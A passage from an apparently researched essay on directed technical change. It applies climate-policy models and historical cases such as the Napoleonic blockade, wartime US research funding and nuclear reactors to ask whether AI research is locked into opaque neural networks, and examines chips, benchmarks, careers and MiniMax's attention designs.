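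Even a very small penalty can make the original policy fail. She takes the subsidy that is just sufficient without friction and applies it when a full switch reduces clean researchers' efficiency by 5%. No researchers switch, and dirty technology improves for another five years. This makes clean research even less attractive, so the subsidy falls further short each period until the environment collapses.

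This failure depends on the government paying the bare minimum, which Nowzohour assumes because real subsidies are costly. In the earlier worked example, a 5% penalty raises the looser threshold from 144% of profits to about 157%. A government that had paid 160%, the stricter threshold, would still have moved everyone. With a 25% penalty, 160% would not be enough for an immediate full switch, which would require a subsidy of about 228%.

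A government that knows about the friction does best to pay more at the start and accept a slower switch. With penalties of 25% or more, scientists move over 10 to 30 years instead of five. The subsidy lasts 50 to 60 years whatever the size of the penalty, because clean technology still has to catch up and delay widens the gap. So friction mainly makes the intervention larger, and a slow response in the early years does not by itself mean that the intervention has failed.

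The size of the penalty in practice is unclear. Nowzohour cites evidence that skills in science and engineering go out of date quickly, and that much of the progress in closing the gap between renewable and fossil technology came from specialised new firms. New firms don't have to retrain fossil-fuel researchers, but they need more equipment per unit of sales for up to two years after their first green revenue, and they have more trouble getting finance.

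Diminishing returns within each field also make the switch less complete. In a 2018 model by Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl, which Nowzohour summarises, each additional scientist in a field adds less, so research can split between clean and dirty technology.

### Equipment that lasts

The 2012 model also assumes that firms can adopt better machines immediately. *Directed Technical Change With Capital-Embodied Technologies*, by Lennox and Witajewski, instead ties each technology to long-lived equipment. A power company that has just built a gas plant loses money if it replaces the plant early, which slows the move to clean energy. The best clean research subsidies are then higher and last longer than in a model without this feature, and the planet warms more. When energy technologies can also draw on progress in the rest of the economy, the best subsidies and taxes are lower.

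AI developers buy expensive chips too. Whether this would lengthen an intervention depends on how soon they replace the chips and whether the same chips can run an alternative design efficiently.

### Objections to the model as a whole

Hourcade, Pottier and Espagne criticize more than the slow growth and high elasticity described earlier. In their 2014 article, they also dispute the figures for how much carbon oceans and forests absorb and how productive researchers are. The carbon figures determine how much time a government has to act on climate change, so they matter little outside climate policy.

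Research productivity matters for any technology. In the worked example, if a sector with all the scientists improved by 5% per period instead of 10%, the subsidy would start at nearly the same level but last about 75 years instead of 40.

More broadly, Pottier and colleagues argue that the model contains too little detail to inform policy, and that its mathematical convenience does not make up for questionable numbers and a lack of control over what the model implies. They call the model's economy "incorporeal" because it lacks the physical equipment and institutions that slow real transitions. Nowzohour partly defends the original paper, pointing out that Acemoglu and colleagues discussed at length how much the results change with the parameters, and simply simulated the values they preferred.

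That answers the charge that they hid the sensitivity, but not the charge that the results are fragile, which her own tests support. If the government designs its policy for an elasticity of 3 and the true elasticity is lower, the policy fails, and scientists return to dirty research by the time the subsidy no longer makes up for weak demand.

For AI, the lack of detail is probably the more serious problem. Energy has a common unit, since a kilowatt-hour from a solar panel does the same job as one from a coal plant. AI systems differ in which tasks they can do at all, so it is harder to say how far one branch is behind another or how readily users would switch.

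### What one would have to measure

The table applies the assumptions to AI by analogy. The middle column comes from the climate models, and the last column lists measurements that would show whether AI research resembles those models.

| Assumption in the 2012 model | What happens to tipping if it is wrong | What to measure in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stays within its branch | With enough sharing, there is no lock-in, and the gains from a temporary push fade | How much of the training methods, data and software behind opaque models also improves interpretable or modular ones, and the reverse |
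| Users switch easily between branches | With a lower elasticity, less sharing is enough to prevent lock-in. Below 1, a temporary push has no lasting effect | How many users change systems when one becomes cheaper at the same performance |
| Further progress does not get harder | Rising difficulty helps the lagging branch and weakens lock-in | How much research and computation each successive improvement takes on each branch |
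| Using a technology does not improve it | Learning by doing makes a switch harder to start but larger once it happens | Whether developers with more users improve faster on the same research budget |
| Doubling the scientists doubles the improvement | Diminishing returns allow both branches to continue and make lock-in less likely | How much faster a branch improves when its staff and computation double |
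| Scientists can change fields without loss | The subsidy must be larger at the start, and one that is slightly too small may move nobody | How long researchers who change branches take to become as productive as before |
| Firms can adopt new technology at once | The subsidy must be larger and last longer | How long chips and data centres stay in use, and how efficiently they run the alternative |
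| The lagging branch improves quickly once researchers join it | Slower progress lengthens the subsidy, with little effect on its starting size | How fast the compute multiple falls as funding and staff increase |
| The number of scientists is fixed | If the total can grow, a push takes fewer people away from the leading branch | Whether new funding brings people into AI research or only moves them between projects |

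## What temporary shocks did to other technologies

Historical evidence can test two claims behind the climate models. The first is that research in a branch of technology leads to more research in that branch, and the second is that a temporary push can have a lasting effect on the direction of research. Economists have better evidence for the first, because pushes seldom end cleanly. Governments often replace one kind of support with another, or the technology gains a new customer before the funding stops.

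### Path dependence in car patents

In *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) collected car-industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents on internal combustion engines as dirty and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean.

A carmaker with many electric-vehicle patents may file another because its own engineers know the field well, or because it can learn from the work of other firms nearby. Aghion and colleagues estimate these effects separately by counting the firm's own earlier clean and dirty patents and those of other inventors in the countries where the firm's researchers work. Firms tend to produce more clean patents if they have a history of clean patenting, and also if the inventors around them do.

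Carmakers sell to different mixes of countries, so they face different fuel prices, including taxes, in the same year. Those facing higher prices innovate more in clean technology and less in dirty technology. Aghion and colleagues simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology.

This is good evidence for state dependence, but the simulated policy is a tax, not a push that a government later withdrew. It is also consistent with Donald's estimates, which imply that cars are not locked in, because a carmaker's history can influence its next patent without being strong enough to keep the whole industry on one technology.

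### The blockade and French cotton

In 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, the first machines to spin many cotton threads at once, and France had about 900. Britain also prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. French manufacturers could get blueprints and a few British and Irish engineers, but they lacked experience running the machines.

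During the wars of 1803 to 1815, Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of Continental Europe. Traders began evading the blockade almost immediately and moved to longer routes. British yarn bound for northern France had to go through the German regions or southern Europe, while the routes to southern France hardly changed. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) uses this accidental difference to compare regions that gained a lot of protection from British competition with regions that gained little.

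In a 2015 draft on the Napoleonic blockade, Juhász counted spindles in handwritten industrial surveys and reconstructed the trade routes from a shipping newspaper, *Lloyd's List*. Her estimates predict that a region at the 75th percentile of the increase in trade costs added more spinning capacity than one at the 25th, by an amount about equal to the average region's capacity at the end of the blockade.

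The advantage also grew after the blockade ended. For each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the protection, it had about 3 extra in 1840 and 5 or 6 in 1887. Old equipment doesn't explain this, because the machines were cheap and wore out within about ten years. The slow spread of British technology across the whole country doesn't explain it either, because spinning shrank in the more southern regions. Regions with more spinning also had higher industrial value added per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

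Two facts weaken the case for calling the protection temporary. Tariffs on cotton goods between Britain and France followed the blockade, so northern spinners lost their advantage over the south but still did not face free competition from Britain. And French industry had not caught up decades later. In *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, the pseudonymous blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) quotes an estimate that French output per worker in cotton spinning was about 40% of Britain's in the late 1850s. French cotton yarn and cloth cost about 25% more than in Britain, even though wages were more than a third lower. However, Juhász reports that French cotton exports rose substantially after the wars, also relative to British exports, which would have been unlikely if the industry were wholly uncompetitive.

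The blockade moved an existing technology to new places, as French spinners adopted machines that already worked in Britain. Juhász told the American Economic Association in 2017 that arguments for protecting young industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". A laboratory building an interpretable alternative to today's AI models would have no finished version to copy, so the French case is a better analogy for adopting a technology than for inventing one.

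### Wartime research in the United States

The closest historical parallel to a temporary push on research itself is the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Between 1940 and 1945 it paid companies and universities to develop radar, mass-produced penicillin and much else, and the government then closed it. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) traces all 2,254 of its contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, and the patents that came from them. At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share.

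OSRD chose projects mainly for their military use, with little thought for later civilian demand. Radar accounted for 0.2% of American patents between 1933 and 1940 and 6.6% of OSRD's patents. The military focus reduces the main problem in such studies, which is that governments may fund technologies that were about to grow anyway.

Gross and Sampat grouped American patents into clusters by county and technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, and nuclear technology in Alameda County, California. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded, and tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, the heavily and lightly funded clusters grew in parallel. Afterwards, a cluster with twice the OSRD share had 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels.

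The growth was delayed. In Middlesex County, home of the MIT laboratory that led radar research, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. They then fell back to the pre-war level, but by 1965 they were more than ten times that level. Someone evaluating the programme in the late 1940s could reasonably have concluded that its effect had disappeared.

Gross and Sampat then ask why the effect lasted. Neither patents that cite OSRD inventions nor later patents by OSRD's contractors explain it. The effect was also similar in clusters with high and low shares of government-funded patents after the war. This counts against the most serious alternative, that the effect lasted because the government paid for a great deal of research in the same places during the Cold War. The best remaining explanation is that research attracted more research. Local firms patented more, firms from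 elsewhere moved work into the funded clusters, and companies with no earlier patents started up there. The effect was about twice as large where there was a leading university.

The whole effect of OSRD funding came from the 5% of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s. The same kind of funding had no detectable lasting effect in other counties. Patenting also declined after the war in the clusters with the least OSRD funding, so part of the gain in better-funded clusters may be research that moved there.

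To find out whether the programme changed the direction of national research, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with Britain and France. In the most heavily funded technologies, patenting rose over 50% more at the American patent office than at the other two. This national result is more relevant to the question about AI than the local results, because it concerns which technologies a country develops and not only where. It is also weaker evidence, because the test for later government funding covers only the local clusters, and Cold War demand for electronics may account for some of the national shift.

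Wartime electronics also had no strong incumbent to displace, since OSRD supported fields that were small or barely existed. In the climate model, by contrast, policy has to draw scientists away from a technology that is ahead and profitable. A subsidy for interpretable AI would likewise have to compete with companies that are hiring the same people to scale opaque models.

### The submarine reactor

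The US government helped one reactor design become dominant in nuclear power, according to Robin Cowan's 1990 account, which Gans (2024) summarises in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. After the Second World War, engineers could cool a reactor and slow its neutrons with ordinary water, called light water, or with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the US Navy chose light water for its submarines, and private companies then invested in the same design for power stations. Light-water reactors improved while the others lagged, and they became standard in most countries, though not in Canada.

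The Navy wanted a reactor for a submarine, which has different requirements from a reactor for generating cheap electricity. A temporary intervention can therefore accidentally decide which technology wins, through a buyer pursuing its own purposes. The case resembles Arthur's small events, except that this event was a large military programme.

But it is a history of one technology, without a comparison group. The early cost figures are for reactors that engineers had barely begun to develop, and nobody knows how heavy-water reactors would have performed after decades of equal investment. Canada kept its own heavy-water design and exported it, and India based most of its reactors on that design. This suggests that determined buyers could avoid the leading design.

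Gans also models two competing designs in which users can switch freely in every period. If one design is a step ahead and scientists divide equally between the two, a scientist who works on the leader expects more than twice the return of one who works on the other. Research therefore concentrates on the leader even without switching costs.

He does not conclude that a regulator should always fund the lagging technology. When nobody knows which design will be harmful, more research on the leading one may make it valuable enough to keep using even if it does some harm. He generally prefers making developers pay for damage afterwards to restricting a technology beforehand. Anyone proposing to steer AI research has to address this argument, because opaque models may prove manageable, and money spent on alternatives might do more good improving them.

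Gans mentions two cases in which governments forced a switch, away from chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and lead in petrol. The replacements were more expensive at the time, and regulation encouraged research on them before firms adopted them. Those rules stayed in place, however, so they show the effects of lasting restrictions rather than temporary ones.

### Cheap gas and green patents

Between 2007 and 2018, American production of shale gas, which companies extract by fracturing rock, increased more than twelvefold. Gas replaced much of the coal in power stations and emits less carbon, so emissions from electricity fell. In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) found that renewable energy's share of American patents fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Green patent filings by American inventors, including those for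 nuclear power and biofuels, dropped from 2,955 to 860 over the same years.

Cheap gas may be the explanation, since it makes improving fossil-fuel technology more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues tested this by comparing 32 countries from 1978 to 2016. They found that when the gas price was 1% higher, the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents was about 0.25% higher two years later. They call this a correlation, and they note that inventors may also have run out of easy improvements in green technology.

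The estimate looks too small to explain the whole fall. It implies that green patents would fall by about 16% relative to fossil ones if gas prices halved, but the renewable share of all American patents fell by more than half. The regression controls for worldwide changes in each year, which may hide part of the effect. The relationship is stronger without that control.

The same decline occurred in France and Germany, which do not produce shale gas, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that European inventors sell abroad and that Europe's own gas market was changing. Solar power was also losing subsidies in those years. Spain cut its payments to solar producers sharply in 2008, and Germany made a series of cuts from 2010. Meanwhile, Chinese manufacturers were making panels much more cheaply. The regression controls for public research budgets but not for payments to people who generate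 renewable electricity, so some of the fall in research could be the result of governments withdrawing support from a lagging branch. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that Chinese panels were the main cause in the United States, because wind patents fell as well.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that public and private research accounts for about 60% of the worldwide fall in solar panel costs between 1980 and 2012. If so, a decline in patenting would eventually slow further improvement, even while factories get better at making existing panels.

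In a model fitted to the American electricity sector, a boom in cheap gas lowers emissions by about 4.5% in the short run. In the long run it moves scientists to fossil-fuel technology, and by 2100 emissions are 30 to 35% higher than without the boom. If policies stay at the levels of 2006 to 2020, the economy falls into a "fossil-fuel trap", in which the boom prevents a move to clean energy that would otherwise have happened.

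The United States escapes the trap, though after a long delay, if the clean-energy support in the Inflation Reduction Act is permanent. The National Bureau of Economic Research's abstract of *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* gives the trap as the outcome without mentioning this condition. Congress cut back much of the Act's support for wind and solar power in 2025, so the assumption of permanence no longer holds.

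Gas is still cheap, so this case doesn't show what remains after a shock ends. It does suggest that a cheaper leading technology can draw research away from its rivals without anyone intending it. A large fall in the cost of computation would be the equivalent in AI, if chips suit opaque models better than the alternatives.

### Was the keyboard a mistake?

None of these studies proves that the winning technology was worse. The best-known argument that an inferior technology won is the economic historian Paul David's 1985 account of the QWERTY keyboard. Manufacturers settled on the layout for mechanical typewriters in the 1870s. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had those machines, and offices kept buying them because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak designed a rival layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that faster typing would repay the cost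 of retraining within about ten days. If so, businesses had been passing up an easy gain for decades.

In 1990, Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the evidence and found that Dvorak, who stood to profit from his patent, had been the Navy's expert on this kind of study. In 1956, another American government agency retrained one group of typists on Dvorak's layout and gave QWERTY typists extra practice, but the retrained typists did no better than the QWERTY typists. Against this background, Puffert reports a small advantage for Dvorak's layout.

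In their later work, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. Sometimes history determines the outcome and nothing is lost, as when a country settles on which side of the road to drive on. Sometimes people make a choice that they later regret, although they could not have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that both happen, but doubt that people often stay with an inferior technology when they could have recognised the better one and switching would have been worthwhile. Only this third kind would show a market failure that a well-informed government could correct.

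Their criticism seems right about keyboards, but it mostly does not apply to the better studies here. Juhász, and Gross and Sampat, show that a shock can have lasting effects, and their findings do not depend on the winning technology being inferior. The reactor case is more open to the criticism because it relies on a judgement about how heavy-water reactors might have developed.

Pollution is different because buyers of cheap gas do not pay for the climate damage it causes. The risks of opaque AI systems may likewise fall mostly on outsiders. Advocates of interpretable systems would still have to show that those risks are large and that their alternative would reduce them. Evidence of path dependence cannot establish either claim.

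### What the lasting cases have in common

Pushes with lasting effects usually built up working industries as well as knowledge. OSRD brought academic researchers, manufacturers and soldiers together on the same problems, and Gross and Sampat think this combination mattered more than any single institution. French spinners learned by running factories. The Navy's choice gave reactor companies a design they could develop for another market. A grant programme that only produced papers on interpretable AI would add knowledge but would not build up companies that could make and sell such systems.

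Some support or demand also continued after the original push. Tariffs protected French spinners, former radar researchers worked on defence contracts and in commercial electronics, and power companies bought reactors. It is hard to tell from these cases how often a technology survives when all support and demand end at once. The closest evidence is the postwar clusters with little government-funded research, which kept growing.

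It also helped that competitors could not easily copy what the push had created. Much of the skill in spinning and radar was in people's heads, and many of those people stayed where they were. This fits Donald's argument that borrowing between branches erodes a lead. AI researchers publish a lot and move between companies, so advances in one kind of system may spread to rival systems more quickly.

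Historians and economists also tend to study episodes that had lasting consequences. The blockade affected much of the Continent, yet as late as 1850 the other Continental countries had much smaller cotton-spinning industries than France. Juhász takes this as a sign that adoption was far from inevitable. It also suggests that protection often wasn't enough. Some OSRD projects that began with high hopes also failed, including the attempt to make penicillin synthetically.

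Comparing many regions reduces this problem because the comparison includes places where a push had little effect, but the researchers still chose the episode knowing roughly how it had turned out. Estimating the odds for a new programme would require a list of temporary pushes compiled without regard to their results, including forgotten ones. Gross and Sampat themselves warn that past attempts to create regional technology hubs have often fallen short of their aims.

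## What holds an AI paradigm in place, and how developers leave one

The temporary interventions that had lasting effects in cotton, radar and nuclear power left behind machines, skills and companies that made the next project in the same field cheaper. Similarly, today's chips, software, benchmarks and careers make work on large neural networks easier or more rewarding than work on other approaches to AI. Whether this locks developers in depends on what happens when they try to leave the paradigm, and several have tried since 2024.

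### Chips

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, trace many of the key ideas behind neural networks to the 1950s and 1980s, but nobody could use them at scale until suitable chips, software and data arrived in the 2010s. The most important chip was the graphics processing unit (GPU), developed for video games. It does many multiplications at once, and a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side. In 2012, Google's DistBelief system trained networks on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, the network that set off the current boom, used two GPUs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the rise of neural networks as her main example of the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software.

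The engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, both at Google DeepMind, describe a loop in the blog Computer Architecture Today. Modern AI chips are very good at matrix multiplication, which combines one large grid of numbers with another, so researchers look for methods they can write as matrix multiplications. Those methods get the best results, and chipmakers design the next chips around them. Meanwhile, a different kind of chip doesn't get used because no software supports it, and developers don't write that software because the chip has no users.

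Chipmakers also gained speed by storing numbers with fewer digits, which today's networks tolerate well. Other designs, such as linear attention, tolerate it less. Linear attention needs less computation than standard attention, the step in which a transformer draws on the other words in a passage. Haohai Sun, who led the first stage of training for the Chinese company MiniMax's M2 model, reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that linear attention is far more sensitive to numerical precision than the standard kind. Chips that round more aggressively would therefore widen the transformer's lead, even if nobody intended that.

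One rough measure of this force is the difference between the arithmetic a new design saves and the time it saves. MiniMax's later model, M3, uses an attention method that needs 28.4 times less arithmetic per token (a word or part of a word) when the text is a million tokens long. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reads such a text 14.2 times as fast and writes 7.6 times as fast. These gains are large, but they are only a quarter to a half of what the arithmetic suggests, and the company had to write special GPU code to get them. Some of the difference may come from parts of the computation that the new method doesn't change.

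### Software and training recipes

Programmers also write fast code for a popular design, fix the bugs and share the result, so the next project starts from that code. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with BOM Analysis* (2025) examines 55,997 GitHub repositories. It tracks families of copied neural-network modules and scores each family by how widely it spreads across areas such as language and images, with zero meaning it stays in one area. The average score rose from 0.157 in 2017 to 0.485 in 2024, partly because people who work on images adopted transformers.

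This shows that AI fields increasingly share their building blocks, but not that leaving a paradigm is hard, since shared blocks also make it easy to test a design that changes only one of them.

A design that departs further from the standard one has to catch up with years of tuning. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that an established method inherits its settings, training recipes and equipment, while a new one must recreate much of this before anybody can compare the two fairly. For linear attention, Sun says developers need to solve the precision problem, reuse earlier computation when a conversation continues, and generate text faster by having the model check quick drafts. Standard attention can already do the last two. Sun thinks the problems are solvable.

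The choice of software routine can greatly affect a comparison between methods. One step in M3's attention picks the most relevant blocks of text. At the setting MiniMax uses, its own routine for that step ran 4.3 to 5.1 times as fast as the one in PyTorch, a standard software library. A laboratory that tested the idea with PyTorch's routine would have seen a much slower step and might reasonably have dropped the idea.

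### Benchmarks

AI researchers compare methods on shared tests, a practice that government funders did much to establish. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep it because it lets laboratories compare and build on each other's results, but they object that the survival of ideas now depends on one kind of test. A new approach has to match the scores of heavily tuned systems immediately, or it attracts little money and few students.

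Machine translation is their example of the delay this can cause. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods had better scores and tools and dominated until the mid-2010s. By then, computers, data and training methods had improved enough for neural systems to outscore statistical ones on the same benchmarks. The benchmarks delayed the change, or at least did not speed it up, but the neural systems' scores on them eventually settled the argument.

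Benchmarks can also make an alternative to the dominant approach look better than it is. An earlier MiniMax model that mixed linear and full attention matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. Its weakness on problems that require several steps of reasoning appeared only at a larger scale.

Interpretable systems face a more basic difficulty, because people have to agree on what counts as understanding a system before they can test for it. Arithmetic tests avoid this problem because they have right answers. Coding and mathematics benchmarks give no credit for interpretability, so even a small loss of performance makes an interpretable model look worse.

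### Careers

A 2025 study in *Nature* found that scientists' work has less impact the further it moves from their previous research, an effect called the pivot penalty. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but raises other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences. The reviewer also thinks the study neglects the benefits of changing direction.

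The penalty for changing fields seems to start early. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds it among applicants to doctoral programmes, who have no reputation or network to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new field appears to remove about three quarters of the penalty. Applicants who changed fields and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work.

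*Become a better you* (2021) reports the opposite pattern among publishing scientists, where a larger change of direction goes with a larger rise in citations. One explanation it offers is that people move into fashionable fields, whose papers get more citations. If so, the penalty for changing direction depends on the destination, and may be much smaller for researchers who join the leading branch than for those who leave it.

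Changing research direction carries a career penalty, but thousands of researchers have still done it when the rewards were greater elsewhere. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that more researchers moved into AI than out of it in every year studied, while areas such as theory and computer systems kept losing people. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) finds a similar shift among active language researchers, who published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025.

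### Has AI research narrowed?

In 2020, Klinger and colleagues drew on the theory of directed technical change to test whether AI research was narrowing. They sorted the abstracts of about 110,000 AI papers into more than 500 topics, then measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. The share of work on the most popular topics fell until about 2017 and then began to rise.

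AI papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other AI papers. The smaller number of company papers doesn't explain this, because the difference remained when Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Companies accounted for around 10% of institutional participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects on the same site. Research from Google and Microsoft was especially narrow for the companies' size, followed closely by research from prestigious universities such as MIT.

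A newer measurement covers all of computer science, not just AI. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers from a collection of 2.5 million across five disciplines. The average difference between papers hardly changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost linearly from 2015 to 2025, slowing slightly since 2021. From the most common terms, they conclude that computer science is converging on deep learning and generative AI.

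Some of that fall may reflect changes in how people write. In biomedical papers, much of an apparent decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed stock phrases about licences and author roles. They did not report the same correction for computer science, where the share of papers with one standard seven-section layout rose from 1% to 19%.

Other counts show the same trend. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* reports that AI's share of computer-science publications rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Its index of how unevenly attention is divided, where 0 means equal shares, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over eight years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the number of papers on large language models at ACL, the main conference on language processing, rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025.

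None of these figures shows whether a method is locked in or better than the alternatives, because researchers would gather around it in either case. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that, across more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, interest moved from improving model architecture toward reasoning, agents and safety. Fewer people may now be looking for a replacement for the basic design, whatever its merits.

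### What happened to the transformer's rivals

The field has quickly left a dominant design before. *Citations Are Late* (2026) counts how many language papers used each design. Recurrent networks, which read a text in order and keep a running summary of it, peaked at 43% of papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%. No government subsidized the change. Transformers made better use of the same GPUs because they work in parallel.

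Transformers' weakness is the amount of computation they need for long texts. Full attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Since 2024, developers have tried several ways to reduce this computation.

| Rival | What it changes | What it reuses from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| State-space models such as Mamba, and linear attention | Replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size | GPUs, training text and most other layers. It needs new code to train and run efficiently |
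| Sliding-window attention | Each token looks only at a fixed number of recent tokens | Nearly everything |
| Sparse attention | A quick search picks which earlier passages to look at | Nearly everything, plus special GPU code for the search |
| Diffusion language models | The model fills in or revises many words over several passes instead of writing one at a time | GPUs, training text and usually the transformer itself. Training and writing procedures differ |

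State-space models and linear attention are the clearest challenge to the transformer, because they bring back the running summary it displaced. In principle, the work they do for each new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that linear attention becomes faster in practice at about 8,000 tokens. Many current tasks, such as working through a large codebase, involve much longer text.

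Developers have mostly used designs such as linear attention and Mamba alongside full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines 12 released models from four families, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion weights. Qwen3.5 has one full-attention layer after every three linear ones. Nemotron-H, from the GPU maker NVIDIA, combines Mamba layers with attention. In the Zamba2 models, about one layer in six contains attention and the rest are Mamba layers.

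Others stay closer to the original. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a standard transformer in which most layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, with full-attention layers at regular intervals to carry information across the whole text.

Diffusion language models are a weaker test of lock-in because they change how a model produces text but usually let a developer keep the network, the chips and the data. A developer could adopt them without leaving opaque scaling.

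These releases are evidence against a strong lock-in to the attention mechanism. They also suggest that a rival must run on the same GPUs and learn from the same text to spread, since every design in the table does. A hybrid lets a developer replace part of the transformer and keep the rest in case the new part falls short.

### MiniMax left full attention twice

MiniMax is unusual because it published its reasons for returning to full attention. Its model MiniMax-Text-01 mixed linear and full attention, but its 2025 model M2 used full attention in all 62 layers. Sun explained that no method requiring less computation had reliably beaten full attention in a working product. Testing was the main obstacle, because developers need more computation on harder tasks to tell whether one design is really worse, and some faults appear only in large models.

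The company had also tried sliding windows. It took a model that had begun training with full attention, switched some of the attention to windows, and continued training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table shows selected results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). The first four rows are from the first stage of training, and the others are from after further training on examples.

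| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in a text of 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same in a text of 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from materials in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

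On short texts, the design that needed less computation did about as well, and on a few tasks it did better. It failed on long texts, which were the reason for wanting to reduce the computation attention needs. According to Sun, the parts of the network that look up information far back in a text form early in training, and further training could hardly change them, which is a small case of path dependence. A model that had used windows from the start might have done better, so the experiment shows the difficulty of converting a model more than the limits of the design.

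LMSYS (2025), a group that develops software for running models, called MiniMax's return to full attention a pragmatic choice. It argued that efficient attention will succeed only once evaluation, data and infrastructure mature together. The blog post *minimax m2*, by someone who had worked on efficient-attention models, even argued that MiniMax's reasoning strengthened the case for efficient hybrids, because the company had described a lack of readiness rather than a basic flaw.

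By June 2026 the company had left full attention again. M3 divides a text into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a scoring step picks 16 blocks, always including the most recent. Ordinary attention then runs on only those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens however long the text is. The scoring step learns to match the choices ordinary attention would make. It still scores all the earlier tokens, but this takes little computation.

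Lai and colleagues trained a model with 109 billion weights in this way and found that it performed about as well as full attention. They also report converting an existing full-attention model with almost no loss, which the sliding-window experiment had failed to do. They chose the method partly because it reuses as much existing software and hardware as possible.

The results come from MiniMax, which sells the model and had itself warned that benchmarks can hide the weaknesses of more efficient attention. Still, within about a year the obstacles had become small enough for the company to try again. It seems not to have needed an outside subsidy, because handling long texts had become valuable and it could keep all the savings.

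### Reasoning by reinforcement learning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model repeatedly attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and the steps that led to right answers become more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model and a method in January 2025, and other developers followed within months. By 2026 MiniMax attributed most of the practical ability of its M2 model to training after the first stage, much of it reinforcement learning.

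That is far faster than the change from recurrent networks to transformers, which took about five years after the transformer was introduced in 2017. Developers could add the new stage to models they already had, using chips they already owned.

The new method also made some rivals harder to adopt. MiniMax's M1, which used linear attention, ran into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. According to Sun, developers now have to answer several questions before they adopt a new attention method, including whether reinforcement learning works on top of it. Each successful addition to the leading branch is one more thing an alternative has to support. But longer reasoning also increases the computation that attention needs, so the same change gave developers a stronger reason to look for more efficient designs.

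Techniques can spread quickly in a field that is still hard for newcomers to enter. If a small laboratory discovered a better method that ran on ordinary GPUs, companies with far more computation could copy it and train larger models before the laboratory could raise the money. This would help the leading companies keep their position even if the techniques they use were replaced. Such copying is partly good news for efforts to steer research, because an interpretable design that was shown to work could spread without its inventor winning the market.

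### Did large neural networks simply deserve to win?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered a simpler explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, massive search defeated programs that tried to capture how masters understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

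In his account, researchers keep making the mistake because built-in knowledge helps at first and is more satisfying. But computation gets cheaper every year, so the method that can use more of it eventually does better, while the hand-built one stops improving.

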